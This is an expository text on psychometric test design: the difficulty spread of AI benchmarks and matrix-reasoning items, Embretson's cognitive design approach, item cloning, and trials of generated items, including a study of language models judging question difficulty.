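Rewritten items may also be near-copies of their originals. Results on the two could then be correlated, and the new item would add less information than its position on the scale suggests. Results from the same 12 models set the original scale and helped select the new items, so the difficulties may be less well placed for other models. Sun and colleagues measured how much the gaps shrank but did not test whether the longer benchmarks were better at detecting progress.

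### Why generated items bunch together

A generator can produce any number of items, but sampling its settings evenly doesn't spread their difficulty evenly. Suppose each item has four attributes, and the program picks an easy or a hard rule for each with equal chance. If every hard rule adds one unit of difficulty, then of the 16 equally likely combinations, one has no hard rules, four have one, six have two, four have three and one has four. The items cluster around medium difficulty, just as the totals of several dice cluster around the middle of their range.

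RAVEN works in a similar way. The program picks four rules, one for each kind of attribute, for every component of a layout. Three of the seven layouts have one component and the other four have two, such as an outer figure and an inner one, so an item has either four rules or eight. Raven's own items start with a single relation and add more as they get harder. RAVEN items with the same number of rules still differ in difficulty, because some rules only keep an attribute the same along a row and some layouts have more figures to keep track of. But RAVEN has nothing like Raven's first two sets, where a person completes a picture or a grid of four cells, so a system with a low score on RAVEN might fail even those items or solve them all.

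The mix of items also depends on which setting the program samples evenly. PGM's rules allow up to about 25,800 combinations of one to four rules. If the program sampled evenly from all of them, about 85% of items would have four rules and about one in 900 would have a single rule, because there are far more ways to combine four rules than to choose one. If it first picked the number of rules and then the rules themselves, a quarter of the items would have a single rule. A builder could call either version balanced, but neither guarantees equal steps in difficulty, because a second rule may add more or less difficulty than a fourth.

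A better approach is to generate far more items than the test needs, try them out, and keep those that are evenly spaced in measured difficulty. Sun and colleagues' pruning method selects from existing items in this way. The approach works well with an item generator, which can make extra items with almost no effort. Most of the effort goes into trying them out, and the measured difficulties apply only to test-takers like those in the trial.

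### When the test-takers outgrow the test

Sun and colleagues' measures can't show whether a benchmark is hard enough. Because the measures rescale each benchmark from 0 to 1, a set of arithmetic problems for small children could get a perfect score for evenness even if every model solved every problem.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, put 12 language models and 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks on a common scale. They fitted a four-parameter IRT model to the models' answers, using a neural network to estimate the parameters. The hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. If an item's discrimination is 1, a model two units above its difficulty solves it 88% of the time, and the item gives less than half as much information about that model as about a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty. HellaSwag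 and MMLU were among the easiest benchmarks. The hardest were GPQA Diamond, Chinese SimpleQA and TheoremQA, a set of questions that require applying scientific theorems.

The low ceiling may be partly an effect of the method. When strong AI models keep failing an item, a four-parameter model can fit those failures with either a high difficulty or a lower maximum chance of success, as if the item were faulty. TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond had two of the three highest average difficulties and the two lowest average maximums, so some of their items may be harder than estimated.

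Still, Zhou and colleagues found that items of the wrong difficulty made it harder to rank strong models. They compared the rankings from several selections of items with a ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the same order, the full set of items agreed with people's ranking of the strong models at only 0.24, while the 1,000 most informative items agreed at 0.90. The full set put 13 of 21 pairs of models in the same order as people did, and the smaller set put 20. The comparison covers only seven models, but the difference is large.

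Choosing the 1,000 items with the highest discrimination raised agreement only to 0.38, and the strong models' scores on them did not differ measurably. Those items sharply separated strong models from weak ones, but the strong models were all above the point of separation. An item needs the right difficulty as well as high discrimination, and the information formula includes both.

Benchmark builders have responded by writing much harder questions. In January 2025, Long Phan and colleagues released Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The best model at the time scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Tools may account for some of the increase, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

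If all the exam's items had the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, a model scoring 8% would be 2.4 units below that difficulty and one scoring 74.2% would be 1.1 units above it, a rise of 3.5 units in under two years. The real rise on this scale would be larger, because the items surely differ in difficulty. By comparison, the nine-item test in the earlier example covers 8 units.

On the same assumption, each item gave only 0.07 units of information about the best model in early 2025. This would have risen to 0.25 as scores passed 50%, and it is about 0.19 at 74.2%. The exam therefore measured the leading models poorly when it was new and much better after they had improved. At 95% the figure would be below 0.05, and any wrong answer keys would strongly affect the ranking. An exam like this is a peaked test that its builders set well above the level of the models of the day, and it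 measures best only while models are near that level.

The same problem developed more slowly for Raven's publishers, and they extended the existing test's range of difficulty instead of starting a new test. The 1998 revision kept the 24 items in sets A and B, so testers can use these shared items to compare people who took different versions. A benchmark builder could do the same by keeping a sample of older items at every level of difficulty and adding harder ones. The older items would still be useful for testing small models and models early in training, and an adaptive test would rarely give them to a strong model.

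The hardest items on such a ladder would still be difficult to place, because a builder can't tell whether an item that no model has solved is one unit above the rest or five. Publishers of human tests can usually find some people who can solve their hardest items. A builder testing the leading AI models may have to wait for a better model to learn how evenly the hardest items are spaced.

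## The Cognitive Design System Approach: building items from a model of how they are solved

BenchFill can use 6,144 answers in one round of searching for an item of the right difficulty, because it can measure an item's difficulty only after models have tried it. People who write items by hand can guess how hard a new item will be, but they too must test it to find out, and the trial may rule out many of their items without showing what was wrong with them.

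A designer using Susan Embretson's approach first works out what makes items of one type hard, tests that explanation on people, and then uses it to build new items to a chosen difficulty.

### Validity as a guide to design

In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out what became the standard way to judge whether a test measures a construct. Researchers collect evidence about the scores, such as their correlations with other tests, and check whether it fits the theory. This evidence is available only once the test exists. It can show that a test measures the construct poorly, but it gives the designer little help in writing better items.

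Embretson's 2004 chapter *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence* splits validity into two parts, a distinction she first drew in 1983. *Construct representation* concerns which mental processes, strategies and knowledge an item calls on. Researchers study it by changing a feature of the items and checking whether performance changes as their theory predicts. *Nomothetic span* concerns how test scores relate to other measures, such as other tests or school grades.

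Construct representation can guide design because designers can set the same item features that researchers vary in experiments. Suppose items with more rules demand more working memory, and items with abstract relations demand an ability to abstract. A designer who wants to measure only working memory can then leave out abstract relations. The resulting test should correlate with fewer other measures, so a designer can partly predict nomothetic span from construct representation.

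Embretson (1996), in *Cognitive Design Principles and the Successful Performer*, checked this with two tests of spatial ability. Both ask people to match an unfolded pattern to a folded object, such as a cube. Some people do this without imagining the folding, by describing the pattern in words and ruling out answer options that don't fit the description. Embretson had designed one test so that this method would not eliminate any wrong option. It eliminated many on the other, an established test from an aptitude battery.

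She randomly assigned 209 students to take one test or the other, followed by eight shorter tests of verbal and spatial ability. She then used factor analysis, which explains the correlations among tests in terms of a few underlying abilities. The redesigned test had a loading of 0.33 on the ability to put symbols into words, and the established test had a loading of 0.52. A loading of 0 would mean no connection.

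The simple correlations are less convincing. Scores on the test of putting symbols into words correlated at 0.44 with the redesigned test and 0.41 with the established one. The expected difference appears only after the factor analysis separates verbal from spatial ability. The final groups were also small, with fewer than a hundred students each. The study is therefore modest evidence that changing the items changed what the scores relate to.

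### Modelling how people solve matrix items

Embretson's stages work best for an existing item type whose scores testers already know to be useful. Nomothetic span is then largely settled, and the designer can concentrate on construct representation. For matrix items, she started with Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices.

The first stage is to model how people solve the existing items. Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell had published a theory of this in 1990, supported by experiments, recordings of eye movements and a computer simulation. They identified two main processes. *Correspondence finding* means working out which figure in one cell goes with which figure in the next. *Goal management* means keeping track of the rules already found and those still to be found.

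Yang and Embretson, in *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, list the theory's five relations from simplest to most complex:

1. Identity: a figure or attribute stays the same along the row.
2. Pairwise progression: it changes step by step from cell to cell.
3. Figure addition or subtraction: combining the first two cells, or removing one from the other, gives the third.
4. Distribution of three: the same three values appear once each in every row, like the shapes and fillings in the black-square item.
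5. Distribution of two: a value appears in two cells of the row and is missing from the third.

According to the theory, people try the simple relations first and move on only when these fail. A distribution of three therefore takes more attempts to find than a progression, and people have more to remember. Embretson later found that addition and subtraction don't fit neatly into this order, since people can find them very easy or very hard.

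She represented these demands with two features of an item. The first is the number of rules, which mainly affects goal management. The second is whether the item is abstract, which affects correspondence finding. An item is abstract if the figures in different cells do not match up directly, for example because some cells lack a figure that others have. The black-square item has two rules and is not abstract.

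The theory did not cover how people perceive the figures, since Carpenter and colleagues' program started from verbal descriptions of the cells. Embretson therefore added three features of the drawing. *Overlay* means that figures lie on top of each other in the same cell. *Fusion* means that overlaid figures have lost their separate outlines. *Distortion* means that a figure has changed shape between cells, such as by bending or stretching.

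In the next stage, the researcher tests the model by scoring every existing item on each feature, then using regression to see how well these scores predict the items' difficulty and response times. Response time is a useful second check because, if each extra rule adds steps to the solution, items with more rules should take longer and fewer people should solve them. Embretson's features predicted the difficulty of Raven's items well enough for her to continue to the following stage.

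### Separating features that occur together

Existing items can support a model, but they often can't show how much each feature contributes to difficulty. In published matrix tests, for example, the way the figures are displayed is correlated with the number of rules. In an extreme case, a test might have only one-rule items with separate figures and three-rule items with overlaid figures. If the three-rule items were two units harder, either the extra rules or the overlay could account for the whole difference, and it would be impossible to determine which from these items alone.

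The solution is to build new items in which the features vary independently, which experimenters call *crossing* the features. Here the designer would add one-rule items with overlaid figures and three-rule items with separate figures. The designer could then measure the effect of overlay by comparing items that differ only in that feature.

Embretson built 150 new matrix items, five for each of 30 combinations of rules. The five items in a set used different figures but the same type of display. Because the display varied only between sets, its effects could not be fully separated from those of other differences between the sets. In a later experiment, she and a colleague drew each of eight rule combinations in eight ways. They used four arrangements of the figures (nested, overlaid, side by side or around a platform), each with and without fusion.

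### From features to difficulty

The designer then estimates a weight for each feature. The simplest way is the *linear logistic test model*, which Gerhard Fischer introduced in 1973. It is the one-parameter IRT model with a weighted sum in place of a separate difficulty for each item:

b = w₀ + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

Each q is the item's score on one feature. The number of rules is scored as a count, and a feature that is either present or absent is scored as 1 or 0. Each w is a feature's weight, which is the same for every item, and w₀ is a constant. A computer finds the weights that best fit people's right and wrong answers.

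In this model, two items with the same features have exactly the same difficulty, which is rarely quite true. *Efficiency of computerized adaptive testing with a cognitively designed item bank* (Luo and Yang, 2024) also describes a version that adds an error term for each item to account for any difficulty the features don't explain.

The linear logistic test model also assumes that all items discriminate equally well. Embretson (1999), in *Generating items during testing*, proposed a model without this assumption, the *constrained two-parameter model*. It is the two-parameter model with the same kind of weighted sum for difficulty and a second one for discrimination:

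a = v₀ + v₁q₁ + v₂q₂ + …

For a test of 90 items, an ordinary two-parameter model needs 180 estimates, a difficulty and a discrimination for each item. With Embretson's five features, the constrained model needs 12, with five weights and a constant for difficulty and another six for discrimination. The linear logistic model needs seven because all items share one discrimination. The 180 estimates apply only to those 90 items, but a designer can use the 12 to predict the difficulty and discrimination of an item nobody has taken.

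### A ladder from published weights

Embretson estimated the weights from a large sample's answers to 90 of her matrix items:

difficulty = −2.142 + 0.715 × number of rules + 0.784 if abstract − 0.748 if fused − 0.373 if distorted

discrimination = 1.379 − 0.034 × number of rules − 0.033 if abstract − 0.384 if fused − 0.325 if distorted − 0.504 if overlaid

The table applies these to five designs without overlay, fusion or distortion. The last column, like the model, ignores guessing.

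| Design | Predicted difficulty | Predicted discrimination | Chance of success at ability 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | −1.43 | 1.35 | 87% |
| Two rules | −0.71 | 1.31 | 72% |
| Three rules | 0.00 | 1.28 | 50% |
| Four rules | 0.72 | 1.24 | 29% |
| Four rules, abstract | 1.50 | 1.21 | 14% |

The steps between these designs are 0.72, 0.72, 0.72 and 0.78 units, so the designs are almost evenly spaced, as Raven wanted. The black-square item is second from the bottom.

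Making an item abstract adds about as much difficulty as adding another rule. A designer can therefore reach nearly the same difficulty with two ordinary rules (−0.71) or one abstract rule (−0.64). An ordinary IRT analysis would estimate similar difficulties for these items without explaining them. With Embretson's weights, the tester can attribute the difficulty of the first item to the number of rules and that of the second to abstraction. A person who tends to fail only one kind of item probably has a specific weakness.

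The steps of the ladder are even partly because the formula has a single weight for the number of rules. It would give equal steps even if the fourth rule added much more difficulty than the second. A designer can check whether the steps are equal by estimating a separate weight for each one.

The formula also treats all rules as equally hard. Yang and Embretson instead used *memory load*, a measure that gives more complex relations a higher count. An item with two distributions of three has a load four points higher than one with two progressions. At Yang and Embretson's weight of 0.199 per point, the first item should be about 0.8 units harder, although both have two rules. A designer who wants items evenly spaced in difficulty should therefore control the type of rules as well as the number.

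The weights for fusion and distortion are harder to believe. Both are negative, which would mean unclear or misshapen figures make an item easier. In Yang and Embretson's regression on the full set of 150 items, distortion made items harder by 0.51 units, just short of statistical significance, and fusion had no significant effect. The conflict most likely arises because display varied only between sets of items in this data, so the weights for fusion and distortion may also reflect other differences between the sets. The weights for the number of rules and for abstraction are more credible, since they agree with the theory and have small standard errors.

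### Why overlaid figures measure less well

Overlay had no significant effect on difficulty but the largest effect on discrimination. For a two-rule item, it lowers predicted discrimination from 1.31 to 0.81. Without overlay, a person one unit above the item's difficulty solves it 79% of the time, and a person one unit below, 21%. With overlay, the figures are 69% and 31%.

An item's peak information depends on the square of its discrimination, so the overlaid item's peak is only 38% of that of the item with separate figures. A tester would need about 26 overlaid items to measure as precisely as with ten that have separate figures. By the same formula, an item with overlay, fusion and distortion together would have a discrimination of about 0.10 and give almost no information.

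Embretson suggests that processes outside the construct can lower discrimination. For example, some people who reason well may have trouble untangling overlaid figures that some weaker reasoners find easy. Results on such an item then depend less on reasoning, even if the same share of people solve it.

Overlay is therefore a confound, and a designer who looked only at difficulty would miss it. The constrained model reveals it, which the linear logistic test model cannot do because it gives every item the same discrimination. The designer can then put the figures side by side instead of overlaying them.

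### Item structures and generated items

To produce items in quantity, the designer writes *item structures*. An item structure is a blueprint that fixes the features that make an item hard and leaves the surface content open. The black-square item has this structure, in which letters stand for shapes and numbers for fillings:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A1 | B2 | C3 |
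| Row 2 | B3 | C1 | A2 |
| Row 3 | C2 | A3 | B1 |

In the original item, A, B and C are a circle, a square and a triangle, and 1, 2 and 3 are black, striped and white. The missing cell is B1, the black square. If a program can choose from seven shapes and five fillings, it can assign the letters in 210 ways and the numbers in 60, which gives 12,600 items. All of them have two distribution-of-three rules and the same predicted difficulty.

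Embretson's structures use a similar notation, with extra symbols for attributes such as orientation. Her program, ITEMGEN1, generates six types of nonverbal item by filling a structure with randomly chosen figures. Verbal items are harder to generate, because the structure has to specify a meaning that the program then expresses in suitable vocabulary and grammar.

The designer still tries out the generated items, but mainly to check the weights. If the model is right, items from the same structure should be about equally hard, and differences in difficulty between structures should match the predictions. If the trial confirms the weights, later items can go into the test without their own trial.

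Embretson's eventual aim was to generate items during the test itself. An ordinary adaptive test can choose only from a stored bank. In *adaptive item generation*, the program would work out which difficulty would be most informative, choose an item structure with that difficulty, and generate a new item from it. Embretson compares this to playing chess against a computer, since each new item depends on the person's earlier answers. As of 2004, she had not tried this stage with matrix items.

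### Cloning an existing item

A designer can also generate items without a theory of what makes them hard, by *cloning* an item that already works. *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing* (Bejar, Lawless and colleagues, 2003) did this with mathematics items from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American graduate admissions test.

One of the original items describes a map on which 1 centimetre represents 30 kilometres. Two cities are 2,000 kilometres apart, and the test-taker compares the distance between them on the map with 60 centimetres. To clone the item, the researchers vary the scale (30, 60 or 90), the real distance (2,000 or 4,000) and the units (metric or imperial). A program then divides the real distance by the scale and rounds down to the nearest ten to get the length that replaces the 60 centimetres.

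This gives 12 versions if the two units always match, as they do in the published examples. All the versions share one set of values for difficulty, discrimination and guessing. Bejar and colleagues adjusted the original item's values to allow for differences among the versions, mainly by lowering the discrimination and raising the guessing level. Rounding down always makes the comparison length smaller than the distance on the map, so every version has the same correct answer, and someone who has seen one version has a good chance of getting the next one right.

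*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual terms *radicals* for features that change an item's difficulty and *incidentals* for features that should not. Cloning changes only what the designer believes to be incidentals, so it produces more items at a difficulty the test already covers. A designer using Embretson's approach also sets the radicals, and so can aim for a difficulty where the test has no items.

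Both methods depend on the incidentals not affecting an item's difficulty, but some may. Dividing by 90 may be harder than dividing by 30, for example. Suppose half the clones of an item have a difficulty of −1, half have a difficulty of 1, and all have a discrimination of 1. At ability 0, the chance of success on a randomly chosen clone then rises with ability about 21% less steeply than on a single item of difficulty 0 with the same discrimination. In a simulation by Bejar and colleagues, differences among clones made ability estimates less precise but did not push them consistently up or down. A longer test can make up for the lost precision.

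Cloning needs much less research, which makes it practical for broad subjects such as school mathematics. Bejar and colleagues think methods based on a theory of how people solve the items work best in narrow domains, where researchers can analyse the task closely. Matrix reasoning is such a domain.

### How far the method meets the four requirements

The approach helps most with the spread of difficulty. The designer can choose structures in advance that are evenly spaced in difficulty and make as many items at each level as the test needs, instead of relying on a random generator to produce them.

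The approach also helps designers remove confounds, but only those in the model. Embretson points out that a designer could nearly eliminate the effect of perception in her test by leaving out fusion and distortion. But her model had no features for how people choose among the answer options. She put the correct option in a random position and, as far as possible, kept its relation to the wrong options the same in every item. This keeps some items from having easier options than others. It would not prevent a leak like RAVEN's, which affected every item in the same way, so a designer would still need a context-blind test.

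Structures only partly solve the problem of repeated stimuli. A designer can take one item from each of 30 structures to get a 30-item test with no repeated problem. But the structures share the same five relations, so people can still learn a relation on one item and look for it on the next. A benchmark with thousands of items from 30 structures would, even if the pictures looked very different, have the same weakness as any benchmark made from a few templates.

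The method makes short tests possible by supplying the large range of items that adaptive testing needs. However, predicted difficulties are less accurate than measured ones, so the test needs extra items to compensate. Luo and Yang simulated an adaptive test with 1,000 people and a bank of 300 items from 30 structures. When each item's difficulty was measured, the test needed about 22 items to reduce the typical error in estimated ability to 0.4 units. With predicted difficulties, it needed about eight more if the features explained 75% of the variation in difficulty. According to their fitted curve, it would need about two more at 90% and 19 more at 60%.

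The items with plain and abstract rules range in difficulty only from −1.43 to 1.50. A person of ability 3 would solve the hardest of them 86% of the time, and each of those hardest items would give less than half as much information about that person as about someone of ability 1.50. The formula gives an abstract item with five rules a difficulty of 2.22, but this is an extrapolation, because Embretson's published examples stop at four rules. At the lower end, people can solve Raven's easiest items, the pictures with a piece missing, without looking for rules across cells, so a model of rule-finding does not cover them.

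The weights are also specific to the people whose answers produced them, and different features may make items hard for a different kind of test-taker, such as an AI system. A designer who creates a new type of item needs separate studies to establish its nomothetic span, because knowing how people solve an item does not show whether the score predicts anything else.

Embretson considers the initial effort the method's main disadvantage, since each type of item needs several studies before the weights are good enough to use. That may be one reason theory-based design remains less common than its supporters would like. The 2026 edition of *Educational Measurement*, a handbook for the field, describes many of their recommendations as "still, frustratingly, emergent rather than commonplace." The effort is worthwhile only for designers who need a great many items of one type, which includes most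 builders of generated benchmarks but few publishers of human tests.

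## How generated items have performed when people take them

Embretson's method saves work only if people find new items about as hard as the model predicts. Researchers have tested generated items on people since the 1980s, mostly matrices but also mathematics problems and simpler tasks.

### Embretson's trials

Embretson first tried two versions of her model on the existing items of Raven's Advanced test. One used the number of rules and whether an item is abstract, and the other used memory load instead. Both also included three features of how an item is drawn, namely overlay, fusion and distortion. The first version explained 79% of the variation in difficulty and the second 81%. The rules accounted for most of this, and the drawing features added a little.

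Those percentages are slightly too high, because a regression fits the items used to estimate it better than it would fit new ones. If Embretson used all 36 items in the test's main set, the usual correction would lower the 79% to about 75%.

Her 150 new items, with five versions of each of 30 structures, were a harder test of the theory. Both versions of the model predicted the difficulty of the new items nearly as well as that of Raven's items, and both also predicted response times. However, the weights came from people's answers to the new items, so the trial shows that the same features matter in both sets, but not that a designer could use the weights from one set on another without a trial.

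The later experiment used eight drawn versions of each of eight rule combinations. How an item was drawn affected its difficulty and how long people took to answer, but again much less than the rules did.

### What the theory leaves out

Embretson also compared five IRT models of a large sample's answers to 90 of the items, three from each structure. The simplest model treats all the items as identical, and the fullest gives each item its own difficulty and discrimination.

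| Model (Embretson) | Estimates | Misfit | Fit index | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items identical | 2 | 31,382 | – | 0% |
| Features predict difficulty | 7 | 28,768 | 0.71 | 44% |
| Features predict difficulty and discrimination | 12 | 28,523 | 0.74 | 48% |
| Each structure has its own values | 60 | 26,152 | 0.94 | 88% |
| Each item has its own values | 180 | 25,406 | 1.00 | 100% |

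Misfit is minus two times the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the observed answers, so a lower value means a better fit. The last column shows how much of the drop from 31,382 to 25,406 each model achieves.

Giving each structure its own values closes 88% of the gap. Giving each item its own values requires 120 more estimates and closes only the remaining 12%. Items from the same structure therefore behave very much alike, even though they show different figures. The five features close only 48%, so structures must also differ in ways the theory doesn't describe.

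Researchers disagree about what is missing. One possibility is how people group the figures they see. Yang and Kunda describe work by Ricardo Primi, who distinguished items whose figures group naturally from items where the obvious grouping is misleading. In a misleading item, two figures may look as if they belong together because they are close or similar, when the rule connects each to something else. Primi and several others found that such conflicts strongly affect difficulty, while Carpenter's and Embretson's studies gave more weight to the rules. Embretson kept the type of display the same within each structure, so any effect of grouping that her features missed would appear as an unexplained difference between structures.

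Generating more items from a structure that people have already tried is safer than inventing a new structure and trusting the formula. Testing a few items from each of 30 structures is still far less work than testing thousands of separate items.

### Other matrix generators

Hornke and Habon's students built each of their 648 items by choosing one or two of eight rules, a direction for each rule, and a way to combine them. Two rules could apply to separate figures, to different attributes of one figure, or to different parts of it. According to Yang and Kunda, these choices explained about 40% of the variation in difficulty when people took the items.

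This is half of Embretson's figure for Raven's items, but the comparison is unfair because the percentage depends on the range of items as well as on the quality of the theory. Hornke and Habon's items had at most two rules, so the feature with the most influence on difficulty hardly varied. Suppose the number of rules is the only feature that matters and explains 80% of the variation in difficulty in a bank where items with one, two, three and four rules are equally common. In a bank split equally between one and two rules, the variance in the number of rules would be only a fifth as large. If everything else stayed the same, the number of rules would explain only about 44% of the variation in difficulty.

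In 2010, Laura Matzen and colleagues published the Sandia Matrix Generation Software, which generates items like the three-by-three ones in Raven's Standard test. Each item either changes attributes such as shape, shading or size step by step, or applies a logical operation such as XOR. The software also copies Raven's ways of making wrong answers, for instance by repeating a figure from the grid or altering the correct answer. College students took both Raven's test and items from a generated set of 840, and Yang and Kunda report that the two were very similar in difficulty. This is good evidence that a program can reproduce the difficulty of a handwritten test, but weaker evidence that the two measure the same ability, because items can be equally hard for different reasons.

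The Sandia generator changes only one attribute in each direction. Yang and Kunda explain that changing a second attribute in the same direction does not make the problem harder for people. If figures get both larger and darker from left to right, for example, a person can solve the item by following either change, as long as no wrong answer option matches one change but not the other. This is a problem for any theory that measures difficulty by counting rules, and it may mean that RAVEN's items, whose four rules all run along the rows, are easier for people than the count suggests.

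Wang and Su's 2015 generator, which describes items in formal logic, was built to produce items like those in Raven's Advanced test. It could not reproduce every item, because some transformations were too hard to program. A small group of university students found its items about as hard as Raven's, both overall and when comparing items with the same number of rules. Items became much harder when irrelevant attributes varied at random. PGM's generator adds the same kind of distraction, which may partly explain why people without practice did badly on it.

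### IMak and later generators

Researchers have often had trouble obtaining matrix generators built by others. *Automatic Generation of Figural Analogies With the IMak Package* (Blum and Holling, 2018) describes a generator released as free software and reports a trial with 23 items. Each item is a two-by-two grid whose cells contain a main shape, a trapezium and a dot. The rules rotate or reflect the main shape, move the trapezium or the dot, or remove a line.

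The researchers analysed the answers of 307 people who took the test online. About half were from Germany, a quarter from Indonesia, and the rest from Argentina and other countries. Reliability was 0.89, which is high for such a short test. Among the 185 people who also had scores on eight items from an earlier study, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.79. Those eight items used the same kinds of rules, so the correlation is weak evidence of how IMak scores relate to other abilities.

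People took longer on items with more rules, with a correlation of 0.83 between the number of rules and the average response time. The number of rules was less closely related to the share who answered correctly, with a correlation of −0.60, which explains only about 36% of the variation in that share. Some rules must be harder than others, or harder in combination. Blum and Holling conclude that their rules can predict difficulty "to some extent".

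Before the test, the participants also had practice items for each general type of rule, and the program showed them when their answers were right. This practice reduces the need to discover the rules, and Lösche's experiments suggest that the test may then depend more on working memory.

*Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions*, a 2026 study of how people learn from feedback, used IMak to make a test of figural analogies. Test-takers saw the grid alone and worked out the answer in their heads before seeing the eight options. This makes it harder to solve an item by comparing the options, as networks did with RAVEN.

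*Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package* (Epifania, Brancaccio and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer free generator with a wider choice of rules, including logical operations. Its wrong answers imitate common mistakes on Raven's tests, so a wrong choice can help show where someone's reasoning failed. Epifania and colleagues warn that nobody can say precisely in advance how difficult each rule will be. They suggest that logical rules are probably harder than visual ones, because children develop formal logic later, but treat this as a hypothesis for designers to test. They also cite a recent IRT study of the Sandia items, which supported using them to build tests of graded complexity.

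### Cloned mathematics items

Bejar and colleagues tested their GRE clones on people as well as in simulation. They recruited students who had already taken the real exam and gave them a 28-item adaptive test. The program could choose from 261 ordinary items and 147 templates, and it generated a clone during the test whenever it chose a template. Between half and three-quarters of each person's items were clones.

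For the 243 people with complete data, the new scores correlated at 0.87 with their earlier GRE mathematics scores, which is as high as the correlation between two sittings of the real exam. The result is also impressive because a narrow range of ability usually lowers a correlation, and this group's earlier scores had a standard deviation of 88 points, compared with 143 for all GRE test-takers.

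The average score was 25 points lower than on the real exam. Bejar and colleagues think the volunteers may have tried less hard, and point out that people chosen for high scores tend to score a little lower the next time. They examined the people whose scores had fallen by more than 50 points and found no pattern in the number of clones, the time taken or computer faults. But everyone's test included clones, so without a comparison group taking only ordinary items, the study could not rule out that clones were slightly harder.

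The same volunteers also took one of three forms of a fixed test, which had different clones of the same 20 templates in the same positions. The clones' difficulties correlated at 0.80 to 0.88 between forms. With only about 90 people taking each form, chance error alone would keep the correlations below 1. Response times were also similar for clones of the same template. Bejar and colleagues conclude that the clones were close to interchangeable.

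Generating many clones of an item is not enough to prevent cheating. An adaptive program may keep choosing the same few templates, so a student who has heard about one clone can recognise another from the same template. The researchers therefore recommend using all the templates more evenly and making the clones look less alike without changing their difficulty.

### The cost of predicting difficulty

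In their simulation of an adaptive test, Luo and Yang also measured how much predicted difficulties add to the error in people's scores. The table converts their results for a 30-item test to IQ points. The middle column applies when a designer measures one difficulty per structure and uses it for all the items from that structure.

| Variation in difficulty explained by the features | Error, each item measured | Error, each structure measured | Error, difficulty predicted |
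|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.3 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 70% | 5.3 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| 80% | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

If the features explain 80% of the variation, as they did for Raven's items, relying on predictions instead of running a trial adds only about 0.6 IQ points to the typical error. Luo and Yang got consistent results with a real bank of mental-rotation items they had built using Embretson's approach.

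In the table, measuring each structure's difficulty is hardly better than predicting it. This is because in Luo and Yang's simulation, all the variation in difficulty that the features didn't explain was random from item to item, even within a structure. In Embretson's 90-item analysis, about three-quarters of the unexplained variation was between structures. With items like hers, a small trial of each structure should recover much more of the lost precision.

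### Generating items during the test

In 2004, Embretson still had to connect her matrix generator to a testing system and try the combination on people, which she expected to happen that year. Her research on assembling objects, a spatial task, was further along because people had already taken computer-generated versions.

Other researchers have generated items during a test, but with simpler methods or simpler tasks. Bejar and colleagues used clones. *Real-Time Generative Adaptive Digit Span Testing* reports a study of United States Navy recruits who had to repeat strings of digits. A string's length correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with its IRT difficulty, so a program could set a new item's difficulty almost exactly by choosing its length. The study recommends starting with elementary tasks like this and working up to complex ones.

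Matrix items are much further from that ideal. Embretson, Matzen's team, and Blum and Holling all prepared their items before the test began. Their results show that a generator can supply a good matrix test, but not how well a program would measure someone if it invented each matrix in response to the last answer.

### What the research costs

Embretson estimates that test publishers typically lose 30% to 50% of handwritten items in trials. A team that wants 300 good items therefore has to write about 430 to 600. Luo and Yang cite an estimate that a professional item bank costs hundreds or even thousands of dollars per item. At $200 each, the 100,000 items that neural networks of the late 2010s needed would have cost $20 million.

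With a generator, most of the work comes at the start. Embretson's work on matrices required a study of Raven's items, a trial of 150 new ones, a larger analysis of 90, and a separate experiment on how the items were drawn. This initial work is the same whether the designer then makes 300 items or 100,000.

Generated items may rarely fail once the research behind them has been done. In Blum and Holling's trial, all 23 IMak items fitted the one-parameter IRT model, whereas a typical handwritten batch of that size would have lost between seven and eleven. The loss was low partly because the IMak rules came from an earlier study, in which 422 students tried 27 items made with them.

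A publisher may also have little need for a theory of why some items are harder than others. *Educational Measurement* notes that most educational tests were once used mainly to rank people, for example for college admission. A publisher can do that without the theory, as long as the items have good statistics.

### Language models as item writers

A language model can write a plausible new question in seconds, so it could remove much of the cost of producing items. It would be most useful to a test designer if it could also write questions of a chosen difficulty. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related skill by asking language models to label reading and writing questions from a large college admission test as easy, medium or hard. They then compared the labels with the known difficulty levels. The main comparison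 used 217 of the full set of 1,443 questions.

GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down got 62% correct, the best result from prompting a language model. Random guessing would get about a third right. A much smaller model that Wang and colleagues trained on labelled questions did about as well, at 60% to 63%.

More capable models were worse at identifying hard questions. GPT-4.1, at a low randomness setting, correctly labelled 43% of the hard questions. GPT-5.4, at medium reasoning effort, correctly labelled only three of the 65 (5%) and labelled 57% as easy. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model that can easily solve nearly every question has trouble predicting where a student would struggle. Asking GPT-5 to answer as a weak student raised its agreement with the true difficulty levels from 0.14 to 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same instruction gave mixed results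 with other models.

The researchers conclude that test designers should be cautious about asking language models for items of a given difficulty. This is reasonable advice, although the study tested how well models judge existing items, not how well they write new ones. A model might follow a detailed instruction to add a reasoning step even if it can't tell how much harder the step makes the question.

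Wang and colleagues also cite a study by Yi and colleagues that classified mathematics questions into three difficulty levels with 81% accuracy, using eight features that included the number of reasoning steps and the complexity of the calculations. The result fits Embretson's view that difficulty depends on what a person has to do to solve an item, which the wording alone may not reveal. However, mathematics questions may also be easier to classify than reading questions.

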